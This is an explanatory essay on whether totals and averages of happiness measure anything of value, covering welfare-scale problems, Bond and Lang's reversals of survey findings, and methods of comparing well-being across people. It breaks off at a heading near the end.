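# Aggregate happiness as a goal: whether totals and averages of well-being measure anything that matters, and how a social welfare function could be chosen

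## What an aggregate of happiness is and what the objection claims

Aggregate happiness is a single figure, usually a total or an average, that represents the happiness of a whole group of people. It became a moral goal through utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) divides the classical version of the theory into three claims: well-being consists of pleasure or happiness, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, and the right act is the one that maximizes this total. Leibniz was perhaps the first to formulate the doctrine, and Jeremy Bentham made it widely known. Some advocates still want governments to act on it. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a textbook chapter, says a government should try to achieve "the greatest possible happiness for the people."

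Critics doubt that aggregate happiness is a goal worth having. They point out that individual people feel happy or unhappy, but humanity as a whole feels nothing. On this view, a world total is a calculated figure that nobody experiences or wants, and a different formula would give a different figure for the same people. The strength of this objection depends on what goes into the figure and on which of several complaints the critic is making.

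### From a slogan to a quantity

The instruction "Maximise average human happiness" does not yet define a quantity to maximise. Somebody has to give each person a number, put different people's numbers into a common unit, choose a function that combines them into one number, and decide whose numbers to include. The word "average" specifies the function, and "human" narrows the population but leaves open whether people not yet born count. The instruction does not specify how to assign the numbers or what unit to use.

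Each person's number is meant to measure well-being, or welfare, which is how good things are for that person. One account of well-being is that it consists in happiness. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, find an account based on pleasure and pain too narrow and argue for accounts that include autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng equates welfare with happiness and distinguishes it from getting what one prefers. In an example from Ng (1990), *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, a man who could expect a fairly happy life volunteers for a fatal mission to help his invaded country, so he gives up his own welfare to act on his preference. Whoever assigns the numbers must also choose a period of time. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* measures well-being by the year and gives slightly less weight to years further in the future.

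A welfare profile lists everyone's well-being in one outcome. If three people have well-being levels of 9, 6 and 4, the profile is (9, 6, 4). A social welfare function is a rule that computes a single number, called an aggregate, from each profile and so ranks outcomes. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism that it has the greatest average. Many other rules are possible. Ng, who defends the sum, writes the general form as w = w(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where each u is one person's utility, and describes addition as only one possibility within it.

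| Outcome | Welfare profile | Sum | Average | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 6, 4) | 19 | 6.33 | 4 |
| B | (7, 6, 5) | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| C | (9, 6, 4, 5) | 24 | 6 | 4 |

A and B contain the same three people, and both the sum and the average are higher in A. When the population is fixed, the sum and the average always rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the sum divided by the same number of people, n, each time. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* leaves out any effect on the number of births when it evaluates a policy, so it can give the sum as its formula and later write that "all that matters is average lifetime wellbeing". Outcome C adds a fourth person at level 5, which raises the total from 19 to 24 but lowers the average, so the two views rank it differently.

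How much of this arithmetic makes sense depends on the scale. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the levels, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also fixes the ratios of differences. One may multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, and the step from 4 to 6 will still be twice the step from 6 to 7. A ratio scale, such as length, also fixes a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

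Sums are useless on an ordinal scale, even if everybody shares the scale. Relabelling the levels in A and B from 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 to 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 preserves their order, but A becomes (7, 5, 1), with a sum of 13, and B becomes (6, 5, 4), with a sum of 15, so the ranking flips. An interval scale with a common unit avoids this problem as long as the same people exist in every outcome. Replacing every u by au + b, with a positive, turns a sum S into aS + nb, where n is the number of people. Since n is fixed, the new sums rank outcomes exactly as the old ones did.

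The choice of zero matters once n varies. If we subtract 6 from every level in the table, the total for A drops to 1 and the total for C to 0. The fourth person now lowers the total instead of raising it, though no one's life has changed. Comparing totals across populations of different sizes therefore requires a true zero. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* also needs one, because it counts extra years of life as a gain if well-being in them is above zero. It acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes a ratio scale, on which one person can be twice as happy as another, rather than just the interval scale it had argued for.

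The unit matters just as much. Suppose the third person's numbers are in a coarser unit, so that each point is worth three of the others'. A is then (9, 6, 12) and B is (7, 6, 15), so B has the higher total, 28 to 27.

Two requirements rule out some functions. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. Anonymity holds that swapping which person has which level does not change the ranking. So (9, 6, 5) is better than (9, 6, 4), and (4, 9, 6) is exactly as good as (9, 6, 4). Blackorby and colleagues base the second part of Pareto on the idea that a better outcome must be better for at least one person; without it, they warn, we risk recommending "empty gestures". Anonymity excludes a sum that counts one person double, and Ng uses it to get from weighted to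 unweighted addition once the numbers share a unit. Neither requirement determines whether A or B is better. In B the best-off person has two points fewer and the worst-off has one more, and we need a particular function to decide which difference matters more.

### Two meanings of "social welfare function"

Economists use the term for two notions that Pattanaik, in *Social Welfare Function*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, calls "related, though distinct".

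The older kind of social welfare function goes back to Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reconstruct it as follows. A function E gives a welfare number E(x) to each allocation x of goods and work. If two allocations get the same number whenever each individual is as well off in one as in the other, then E(x) can always be written as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where each U represents how well off one individual is and W combines them. W could be the sum of the U values or the lowest of them. Bergson and Samuelson did not choose a particular W. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", and Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that leaving W so open made the function useless for policy decisions.

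Samuelson also wrote of an "infinity of equally good indicators", but there he was referring to the numbers used to label individuals' levels of well-being, which is a separate point. An economist can renumber those levels and adjust W to match without changing any social ranking. Choosing between the sum and the average is similarly harmless for a fixed population because both give the same ranking, but the sum and the lowest level rank A and B in opposite orders. A critic who complains of the many possible functions must mean differences that change the ranking.

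Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) introduced the other notion of a social welfare function, a rule that takes each individual's preference ordering of social states and returns a social ordering. Its inputs are rankings without welfare numbers, and it must return a consistent ordering for every admissible combination of them. Majority voting does not meet this requirement. If three voters rank three options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Arrow described his rule as a method of choosing which function of Bergson's type will apply, and he thought the formal difference not too important. It has mattered since, because his impossibility theorem concerns rules that take only rankings as inputs. From here on, "social welfare function" means a function of individual welfare, the older sense, except where Arrow's name is attached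 to it.

### Three claims inside one objection

The complaint that a happiness total is made up runs together three claims:

1. Construction: no such quantity exists until someone constructs it.
2. Value: the quantity has no value of its own.
3. Selection: nothing singles out one function from the many.

Utilitarians can accept much of the construction claim, since Bentham already treated the social good as a composite of what individuals desire. Arrow contrasts this view with the old "Platonic" belief in a social good that exists independently of individual desires. Some sceptics also suspect that comparing people's welfare presupposes a social mind. Coakley (2015) lists this worry among several and thinks it can be answered. The worry seems misplaced for the arithmetic itself, because a class of pupils has an average height without having a collective body.

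A quantity that somebody constructed need not be worthless or arbitrary. The tally in a two-option referendum, for example, does not exist until someone organises a vote. Yet Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds to every changed vote. A democrat may also hold that majority support is valuable in itself, whatever policy results. If the democrat is right, the tally is constructed but neither worthless nor arbitrary.

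The value claim is about ethics, so a person can make it while accepting all the arithmetic. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* quotes Bennett's jibe at philosophers who, besides regretting that a person lacks happiness, "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person". Bennett is mocking the habit of treating happiness as a substance the world should contain more of, and people as its containers. A utilitarian can agree with this criticism. In a discussion of the *separateness of persons*, the utilitarian philosopher Chappell denies that there is one good thing, "the global happiness", and holds that each person's happiness is a distinct good that matters for itself and carries equal weight. A sum might still represent how those goods weigh against each other without being a further good.

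The combined mass of humanity is a case in which only the value claim holds. That mass existed before anyone estimated it, and adding up individual masses is the right way to calculate it, because a scale with everybody on it would show the same total. But hardly anyone thinks a heavier humanity is better in itself.

The remaining question is how to choose a social welfare function. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk they took summing for granted, and it had no clear foundation until John Harsanyi supplied arguments in the twentieth century. Some who work with the sum still consider the choice open. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* compares two people with happiness levels of (8, 2) to the same two at (5, 5), which gives equal sums. A function that gives more weight to gains for the unhappy favours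 (5, 5); adding square roots, for instance, gives 4.24 for (8, 2) and 4.47 for (5, 5). A function that considers only the least happy person also favours (5, 5). According to the chapter, choosing among these functions "is not a scientific matter", and views will differ however much the science improves.

The selection claim could be true even if the other two were false. Suppose everyone's well-being could be measured on a shared ratio scale, so that the total and the lowest level could both be discovered. Suppose too that raising either one makes a world better in itself. A's total is one point higher than B's, but its lowest level is one point lower, and there might still be no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other.

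How serious this problem is varies from case to case. The chapter recommends computing the difference in the sum and then checking how much the result changes under other assumptions about the function. Moving from (9, 6, 4) to (9, 7, 5) is an improvement on every function that respects the Pareto principle, so there is no need to choose among them. Between A and B, the sum favours A, and so does the sum of square roots, by 7.45 to 7.33. Reversing the ranking takes a function that gives much more weight to the worst-off, such as the sum of the negative reciprocals or the lowest level alone.

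## Putting a number on one person's happiness

To write a profile such as (9, 6, 4), someone has to decide that the first person is at 9. A researcher might get this number by recording how the person feels from moment to moment, asking how satisfied she is with her life, working out how far she gets what she prefers, or scoring her life against a list of goods. These methods can give different numbers for the same life.

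### What goes in

Moment-by-moment feeling is closest to what Bentham had in mind. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call it instant utility. In the experiments they describe, people reported it by moving a sliding knob while they watched a film, or by rating their discomfort every 60 seconds during a medical procedure. Pleasure and displeasure meet at a neutral point, much as hot and cold do, so the scale has a natural zero. The reports form a curve over time, and reducing it to one number requires a rule for combining moments.

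Life satisfaction surveys ask respondents to combine the different parts of their lives into one score themselves. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. The question costs little to ask, but nobody knows exactly how people arrive at their answers.

Economists usually infer utility from choices. One standard method uses gambles to build an interval scale. The worst outcome gets a 0 and the best gets a 1. The economist then looks for the gamble between those two that a person finds exactly as attractive as some middling outcome. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome gets 0.7.

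Measuring well-being with a list of goods requires a score and a weight for each good. Suppose one life scores 8 for health and 3 for accomplishment, and another scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the second life has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If health counts three times as much as accomplishment, the first life has the higher average, 6.75 to 5.5.

Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the gap between feeling and choice with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One of them gives him a painful shock every morning. He never remembers it, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and anyone who judged his welfare by his choices would rate the two toasters equally.

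People with normal memories do something similar. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a "Peak-End" rule: people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, that average had a correlation of 0.67 with later ratings of the whole procedure, compared with 0.03 for duration, although some procedures lasted far longer than others.

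So the added half-minute makes the episode worse if we add up the felt moments, but better if we go by what people remember or choose. These were short episodes in which people had nothing to do but endure or watch, and we can't assume that someone judging her whole life neglects duration to the same degree. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) points out that when people make choices about the future, they underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to.

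### What a 0 to 10 answer guarantees

Most data on happiness comes from surveys. If a woman rates her satisfaction at 6 one year and 7 the next, and uses the scale in the same way both times, she has become more satisfied. But her answers give only the order of her satisfaction levels, so the step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. She may reserve 10 for a life she can barely imagine, which would make the step from 9 to 10 very large.

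Relabelling can therefore reverse a comparison of averages, as it did with the sums of A and B. Suppose the two members of one group answer (5, 5) and the two members of another answer (2, 7). The means are 5 and 4.5, so the first group looks happier. Squaring every answer keeps the answers in the same order but changes the groups to (25, 25) and (4, 49). The means are now 25 and 26.5, so the second group looks happier. Any relabelling that makes the step from 5 to 7 bigger than the step from 2 to 5 has the same effect.

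One group stays ahead of another under every order-preserving relabelling of the scale if its share of people above each point is at least as large as the other group's, and larger at some point. The two groups described earlier fail this test, because everyone in the first group is above 4, which isn't true of the second, but only the second has anyone above 6.

### Bond and Lang's reversals

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) work out when answers in ordered categories can show which of two groups is happier on average. This is harder than the problem with the squares, because each category covers a range of feelings. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that "there could be differences in intensity within the categories" that such studies cannot measure.

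A survey question might have three possible answers: not too happy, pretty happy and very happy. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, we can be certain that group A has a higher mean than group B only if three conditions hold. Nobody in A can give the lowest answer, since that person might be miserable without limit. Nobody in B can give the highest, since that person might be happy without limit. The share of A in the top category must also be at least as large as the share of B in the middle one, because everyone from A in the middle category might be near its bottom and everyone from B near its top. Large groups hardly ever meet these conditions. In the World Values Survey, none of 1,300 Malaysians chose the lowest answer, but Malaysia still could not be ranked against any other country.

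Researchers therefore assume a shape, usually a normal distribution within each group. Bond and Lang (2018) show in their empirical appendix that rescaling can still reverse which group has the higher mean, unless the variances are exactly equal. Suppose happiness h has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Replacing h with e^(ch), where c is positive, preserves everyone's order but stretches the top of the scale, and the new mean is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). The variance now raises the mean, so a group with a wider spread gains, as (2, 7) did from squaring. Two groups have equal means when c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). If this value is negative, the bottom of the scale must be stretched instead.

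Married British men, for example, had an estimated mean happiness of 5.395 and a variance of 4.970, while men who had never married had a mean of 5.264 and a variance of 5.788. The formula gives c = 0.32, and any larger c gives never-married men the higher average happiness. Because the size of c depends on each survey's units, Bond and Lang compare the resulting skew with that of American incomes and wealth. They re-examined nine well-known findings.

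| Finding if happiness is normally distributed | Stretch that overturns it | Skew this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than never-married men | Top, c = 0.32 | Less than US incomes |
| Families who used a voucher to leave poor areas are happier | Top, c = 1.33 | Less than US incomes |
| Unemployment costs 1.7 times as much happiness as inflation | Top, c = 0.375 makes the costs equal | Less than US incomes |
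| Americans did not become happier as national income grew | Bottom, c = 0.68 removes the negative relation | Less than US incomes |
| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | Bottom, c = 0.74 for men and 0.64 for women | Similar to US wealth |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | Bottom, c = 0.35 makes the trend statistically insignificant, 4.7 reverses it | Less than US incomes, then more than US wealth |
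| Married women are happier than never-married women | Bottom, c = 2.69 | More than US wealth |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | Top, c = 1.41 | More than US wealth |

The remaining two were the U-shaped path of happiness over the life cycle and the ranking of nations. In several European countries, the U-shape appears or disappears depending on the stretch. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries when the top of the scale is strongly stretched, and last when the bottom is stretched equally strongly. Bond and Lang conclude that only the findings on disability and on married women hold under every stretch in this family that leaves happiness no more skewed than US wealth.

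Bond and Lang compare the distribution of happiness to that of wealth, as a reference point rather than a guideline, but I don't think the comparison is strong evidence about feelings. More important for anyone building an aggregate is their observation that stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect on the mean as keeping the scale and giving more weight to the least happy. If someone adds up the square roots of survey answers, we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the square root corrects the scale or expresses a concern for equality.

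They also tested whether people keep to one standard when they answer. They rejected that assumption in every case the data let them test, given the family of distributions they assumed. The disability case compares the same people's disabled and non-disabled years, so it shows the problem within a single life. On a scale where the two lowest thresholds are fixed at 0 and 1, the threshold for the highest answer was 7.73 in non-disabled years and 6.74 in disabled years. Some of the apparent adaptation to disability may therefore be a lower bar for calling oneself satisfied. When standards differ between people, there is also the problem of finding a common unit.

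### Medians, and how far people bend the scale

One reply is to compare medians instead of means. The median is the level of the person in the middle, and relabelling the scale cannot change who that is. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) develops this approach. The mean and the median of a normal distribution are equal, so *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that if we read earlier estimates as medians, they still hold despite Bond and Lang's reversals.

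Many empirical results hold up when medians are compared, but some still depend on assumptions. In the voucher study, the median person in both groups was "pretty happy", so we can tell which of the two was happier only by assuming a distribution. The median is also a poor substitute for a total. The profiles (1, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 9) have the same median, yet the second is better for two people and worse for nobody, so a ranking by medians violates the Pareto principle.

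Another reply is that Bond and Lang allow bends in the scale that nobody has in mind when answering. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2025, revised June 2026) quantifies the bending. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps between adjacent answers. The paper's measure, C, is the standard deviation of those gaps divided by the largest standard deviation possible. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Squaring the answers gives gaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, so C is 0.19. The gentlest bend that reverses the ranking of (5, 5) and (2, 7) has a C of only about 0.05.

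Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026 to measure how unevenly people space the answers on a life satisfaction scale. Respondents answered the life satisfaction question, then arranged sliders on a line to show how far apart the possible answers had been in their minds. The sliders started in random positions, which alone would give a C of about 0.3. Among the 883 respondents who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.174 after corrections (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% of respondents said they had intended equal spacing, and few had a C above 0.5.

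Sliders record how people picture the numbers, which may differ from how their satisfaction is spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur partly address this problem with other evidence. They asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with actual heights, which gave a C of about 0.14. Doing the same with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.235 in another. Applying these results to satisfaction assumes that people rate it the way they rate height and weight. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite earlier work in which reported satisfaction with jobs, housing and health had a nearly linear relationship with whether people later quit. On the concern that categories hide differences in feeling, they found that a continuous satisfaction scale gave almost the same regression results as one with separate steps. None of these methods measures the spacing of satisfaction directly, but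 their results could easily have disagreed much more than they did.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. If any order-preserving relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the effects can change sign. With bends of the size people seem to use (C from 0.15 to 0.20), the share falls to about 25%, and many of those effects were already weak. In papers mainly about the causes of well-being, a third of the statistically significant effects could be reversed by some such relabelling, and 95% of those needed a C above 0.20.

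The sizes of effects were much less robust. Across studies that measured both, the ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of a unit of log income ranged from about −2 to −5 under plausible bends. In a regression on 1.2 million American survey responses, equal spacing implies that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. A C of 0.20 widens this to between $186,000 and $312,000. This uncertainty hardly matters for testing whether unemployment is bad for people, but adding up gains and losses requires knowing the sizes of the effects.

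### Adding up the moments of one life

If feelings are what counts, there is another route to a number that avoids satisfaction scales. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881 a machine that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure, so that her happiness over a period would be the area under the curve. Kahneman and colleagues ask what one has to assume for the area to be the right measure. Their answer takes the form of axioms about "total utility", meaning how good an extended experience is as a whole:

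1. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling changes nothing.
2. Raising the feeling at any moment never makes the whole worse.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better overall makes the whole better, whatever comes before or after.

These conditions hold if and only if experiences can be ranked by the integral ∫v(u(t))dt, where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v is a non-decreasing function that equals 0 for neutral feeling. The recorded feelings need only be in the right order, with a known neutral point, yet v is on a ratio scale because durations let us compare intensities. If one hour of a certain pain exactly cancels two hours of a certain pleasure, the pain must be twice as bad per hour as the pleasure is good.

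The axioms do not determine v. Suppose an hour contains 40 minutes of mild pleasure, recorded as +1, and 20 minutes of pain, recorded as −3. If v keeps these numbers unchanged, the hour totals 40 − 60 = −20. If v changes only the −3, to −1.5, the hour totals 40 − 30 = +10. Both versions satisfy the axioms, but the hour counts as worth having only under the second. To choose between them, someone has to judge how much pleasure makes up for that much pain.

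A fourth axiom makes v unnecessary. Under this axiom, raising the feeling in two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time does not change their ranking. If it replaces the third axiom, total utility is the area under the recorded curve. But the axiom is plausible only if the record is evenly spaced, so that equal steps on it are equal steps in feeling.

The more general result depends mostly on the third axiom, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tennis already affects how the walk feels, so the record contains everything relevant. That is a reasonable reply about tiredness, but it also commits them to the view that the order of moments has no importance of its own, so a life that goes from misery to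 joy scores the same as its reverse. Some philosophers reject this, and their objection to adding the parts of a life also bears on adding across people. The measure doesn't discount the future either, so an hour of pain next year counts as much as one today.

The area under the curve depends on a scale that stays fixed from one moment to the next, so it is more reliable for an afternoon than for a lifetime. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the scale probably doesn't stay fixed across very different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

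### How much better measurement could help

Some of the arbitrariness at this step comes from ignorance, which research can reduce. If Kaiser and Lepinteur are right that average bending of the scale stays below about 0.20, most clear findings about what makes people more or less satisfied have the direction of the effect right, but estimates of how much one thing is worth relative to another could still be off by a factor of two. Better evidence on which way people bend the scale, not just how far, would narrow that range.

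Experiments may also tell us something about the function v. People neglect duration when they judge past episodes one at a time, but when experimenters showed them the long and short cold-water trials side by side as hypothetical records, they almost always rejected the extra pain. Asking people to compare whole records might reveal how they trade intensity against time. If their answers differed, someone would have to decide whose to use.

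Measuring happiness can't settle whether a social welfare function should use happiness as its input. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Ng's volunteer, who gives up a fairly happy life for his country, may correctly predict how he will feel. A perfect record of his feelings would show how much happiness he lost, but people could still disagree about whether he was worse off, since he got what he wanted more.

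## Finding a common unit for different people

Ann and Bob face four possible outcomes, and an economist has used gambles to give each of them an interval scale. Ann's numbers show how much more she would gain from X than from Y, but not whether she would gain more from X than Bob would from Z. The economist could multiply all of Bob's numbers by 2, or by a thousand, and they would still describe the same preferences among outcomes and gambles. But multiplying them can change which outcome has the highest sum of Ann's and Bob's numbers.

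| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product of gains | Sum with Bob's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.225 | 1.45 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each person's scale here runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. X has the highest sum on these scales, but Z does if we double Bob's numbers. Y has the highest Nash product, which is the product of the two people's gains over the status quo. Ann's and Bob's preferences give us no reason to reject any of the three calculations.

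A small change of unit can alter the choice. If we multiply Bob's numbers by k, the sums are 1 + 0.05k for X, 0.45 + 0.5k for Y and k for Z. X has the highest sum when k is below about 1.05, Z has it when k is above that, and Y never has it.

The product doesn't have this problem, because doubling Bob's numbers doubles every product and doesn't change their order. But the order does depend on the baseline. If we measure Bob's gains from one unit below the status quo, the products are 1.05 for X, 0.675 for Y and 0 for Z, so X ranks first.

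*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Ann is as well off in X as Bob is in Z, from comparisons of differences, such as whether Ann gains as much from X as Bob does from Z. For a fixed population, ranking outcomes by total well-being requires only comparisons of differences, while ranking them by the well-being of the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels.

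### What Robbins denied

The best-known denial that such comparisons can be scientific comes from the economist Lionel Robbins (1932). He was attacking an argument for redistribution that most English economists then accepted. According to this argument, people value extra income less the more they have, so moving money from rich to poor should raise total satisfaction as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins replied that diminishing marginal utility describes how one person ranks different uses of a good, so it doesn't justify comparing a rich person's satisfaction with a poor person's.

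Robbins argued that if you and I disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask A or watch what he does. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking them doesn't help, since each may claim to have more. A test of their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction." If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, Robbins thought we could call the view hateful but could not refute it. William Stanley Jevons had written in the previous century that he saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983).

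Robbins objected to presenting the equality of people's satisfactions as a scientific finding rather than a convention, but he did not conclude that governments should stop assuming it. He was "perfectly willing" to accept that the assumption is convenient, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption are unstable. In a 1938 comment, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with Roy Harrod as "very slender."

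His argument about testing is stronger than his argument that these comparisons are conventional. He supported the second by pointing out that people at different times and places have made very different comparisons. But disagreement doesn't show that something is a matter of convention, since people also held very different views about the distance to the stars before anyone could measure it.

Stuart Armstrong restated the problem in 2012 as an objection to total utilitarianism. If you divide one person's utility function by a billion and multiply another's by some arbitrary constant, both still validly describe what those people want. Adding them therefore requires an essentially arbitrary choice of scale for each person. Armstrong allows an exception for a theory that includes its own method of comparison. A hedonist who thinks that pleasures have real intensities, for example, will say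 that the unit already exists, even if it is hard to find. The argument is most damaging to someone who wants to add up preference satisfaction using only information about preferences.

Giving up on comparisons between people altogether would also mean giving up utilitarian, egalitarian and worst-off-first rules. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that these rules all presuppose comparisons of levels or differences. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, thinks that rational ethics would have little or no content without such comparisons.

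### Giving everyone the same spread

One solution is to standardise each person's numbers. The zero-one rule, also called range normalisation, does this by setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, as in the table. It treats Ann and Bob alike, but the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add an outcome W that Ann would hate, at −1 on her original scale, and that Bob finds no better than the status quo. This doubles Ann's range and so halves her gains. The new scores are (1, 0.05) for X, (0.725, 0.5) for Y and (0.5, 1) for Z. Adding W, which neither of them would choose, has given Z the highest sum, 1.5.

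Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend equalising the variance instead, a measure of how far a person's numbers typically lie from their average. They argue that this best gives everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is right can compare the stakes under each, but they mean the method to apply to people too.

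With the four original outcomes, dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation gives X a sum of 2.55 and Z a sum of 2.48, so X still wins. But suppose we list two versions of X that differ only in the colour of some paint. Ann's numbers are now more spread out than Bob's, because her favourite outcome appears twice, and after normalisation Z beats X by 2.59 to 2.36. This kind of duplication doesn't affect range normalisation, but variance normalisation needs a rule for how much each outcome counts.

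Another problem with normalising afresh for every decision is that every statistical method of this kind can then recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove. When there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gets the same gap between them, so adding up the numbers amounts to taking a majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Their remedy is to normalise once, across all the sets of options that a decision-maker might face, weighted by how probable each set is. The scale then no longer changes whenever someone mentions W, but the exchange rate between Ann and Bob depends on a judgement about which choices are likely to come up.

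Armstrong worked on this question with the same three philosophers. In a later post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that their search for a principled method "failed" in a certain sense, because they found no clear winner. He also notes that a normalisation that respects the Pareto principle cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives, such as W, unless one utility function alone determines the result.

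Giving everyone's range the same length might be a fair way to share out influence over a decision, but it can be a poor way to estimate whose well-being improves more. Suppose Ann's range runs from her least favourite ice cream to her favourite, and Bob's runs from a severe headache to none. Curing Bob's headache then counts for as much as giving Ann her favourite flavour instead of her least favourite. Widening the list of outcomes to include every life that Ann and Bob could lead would help, but it would still assume that the gap between best and worst is equally large for both.

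In 1995, Daniel Hausman used this to argue against preference theories of well-being. He claimed that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, that the rule is unfair, and that an account of well-being that permits no acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes the first claim and argues that the third would undermine other plausible accounts of well-being too. Variance normalisation is a counterexample to the first claim, but it doesn't help much with the unfairness, since it treats the headache and the ice cream in much the same way.

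### Money and sympathy

Money is a unit that people already share, but ranking options by what people would pay for them makes the result depend on who has money to spend. Suppose Ann is richer than Bob. She would pay up to £10,000 for X, he would pay up to £1,000 for Z, and what each would pay for an option is proportional to its utility for them. Then X is worth £10,050 to the two of them together, Y £5,000 and Z £1,000. If Bob were the richer one and the £10,000 and £1,000 limits were swapped, Z would come first with £10,000.

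Some economists hoped to avoid comparing people's well-being by approving any change whose winners could in principle compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman reply that this test still depends on a comparison, because it relies on the assumption that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's well-being, however rich they are. In their example, someone gives $5 so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net. The donor loses far less well-being than the child can expect to gain, yet the child's family might be unable to offer even $5 for the net.

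Another way to compare Ann with Bob is to imagine being each of them. Arrow used the name "extended sympathy" for judgements such as "it is better to be Ann in X than Bob in Z". Harsanyi and others tried to build a theory of well-being on them. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. A third person can have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. If this person also has preferences between gambles on such alternatives, the usual method turns those preferences into a single interval scale that covers both Makena and Laurence.

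But Adam Smith might sympathise differently from Jeremy Bentham, which would give us two scales. Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences would ultimately coincide. Greaves and Lederman think this is false if all we require is that people be rational and fully informed. Suppose one judge, faced with an even chance of being Ann or Bob, would want X, and another would want Z. The first gives Bob's numbers a k below 1.05 and the second gives them a k above it, so we still have no common unit.

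Greaves and Lederman mainly object that every way of developing the theory has a flaw. A judge might think that Makena would be better off with fish, and if that judge's view counts, the theory overrides what Makena wants for her own life. If only unanimous judgements count, a great many comparisons may have no answer. The remaining versions avoid both problems but leave the connection between preferences and well-being partly ungrounded, which Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive. They conclude that a preference theorist should look elsewhere for interpersonal comparisons. Their argument still allows extended sympathy to be used for guessing at facts that hold for other reasons.

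### What similar bodies can tell us

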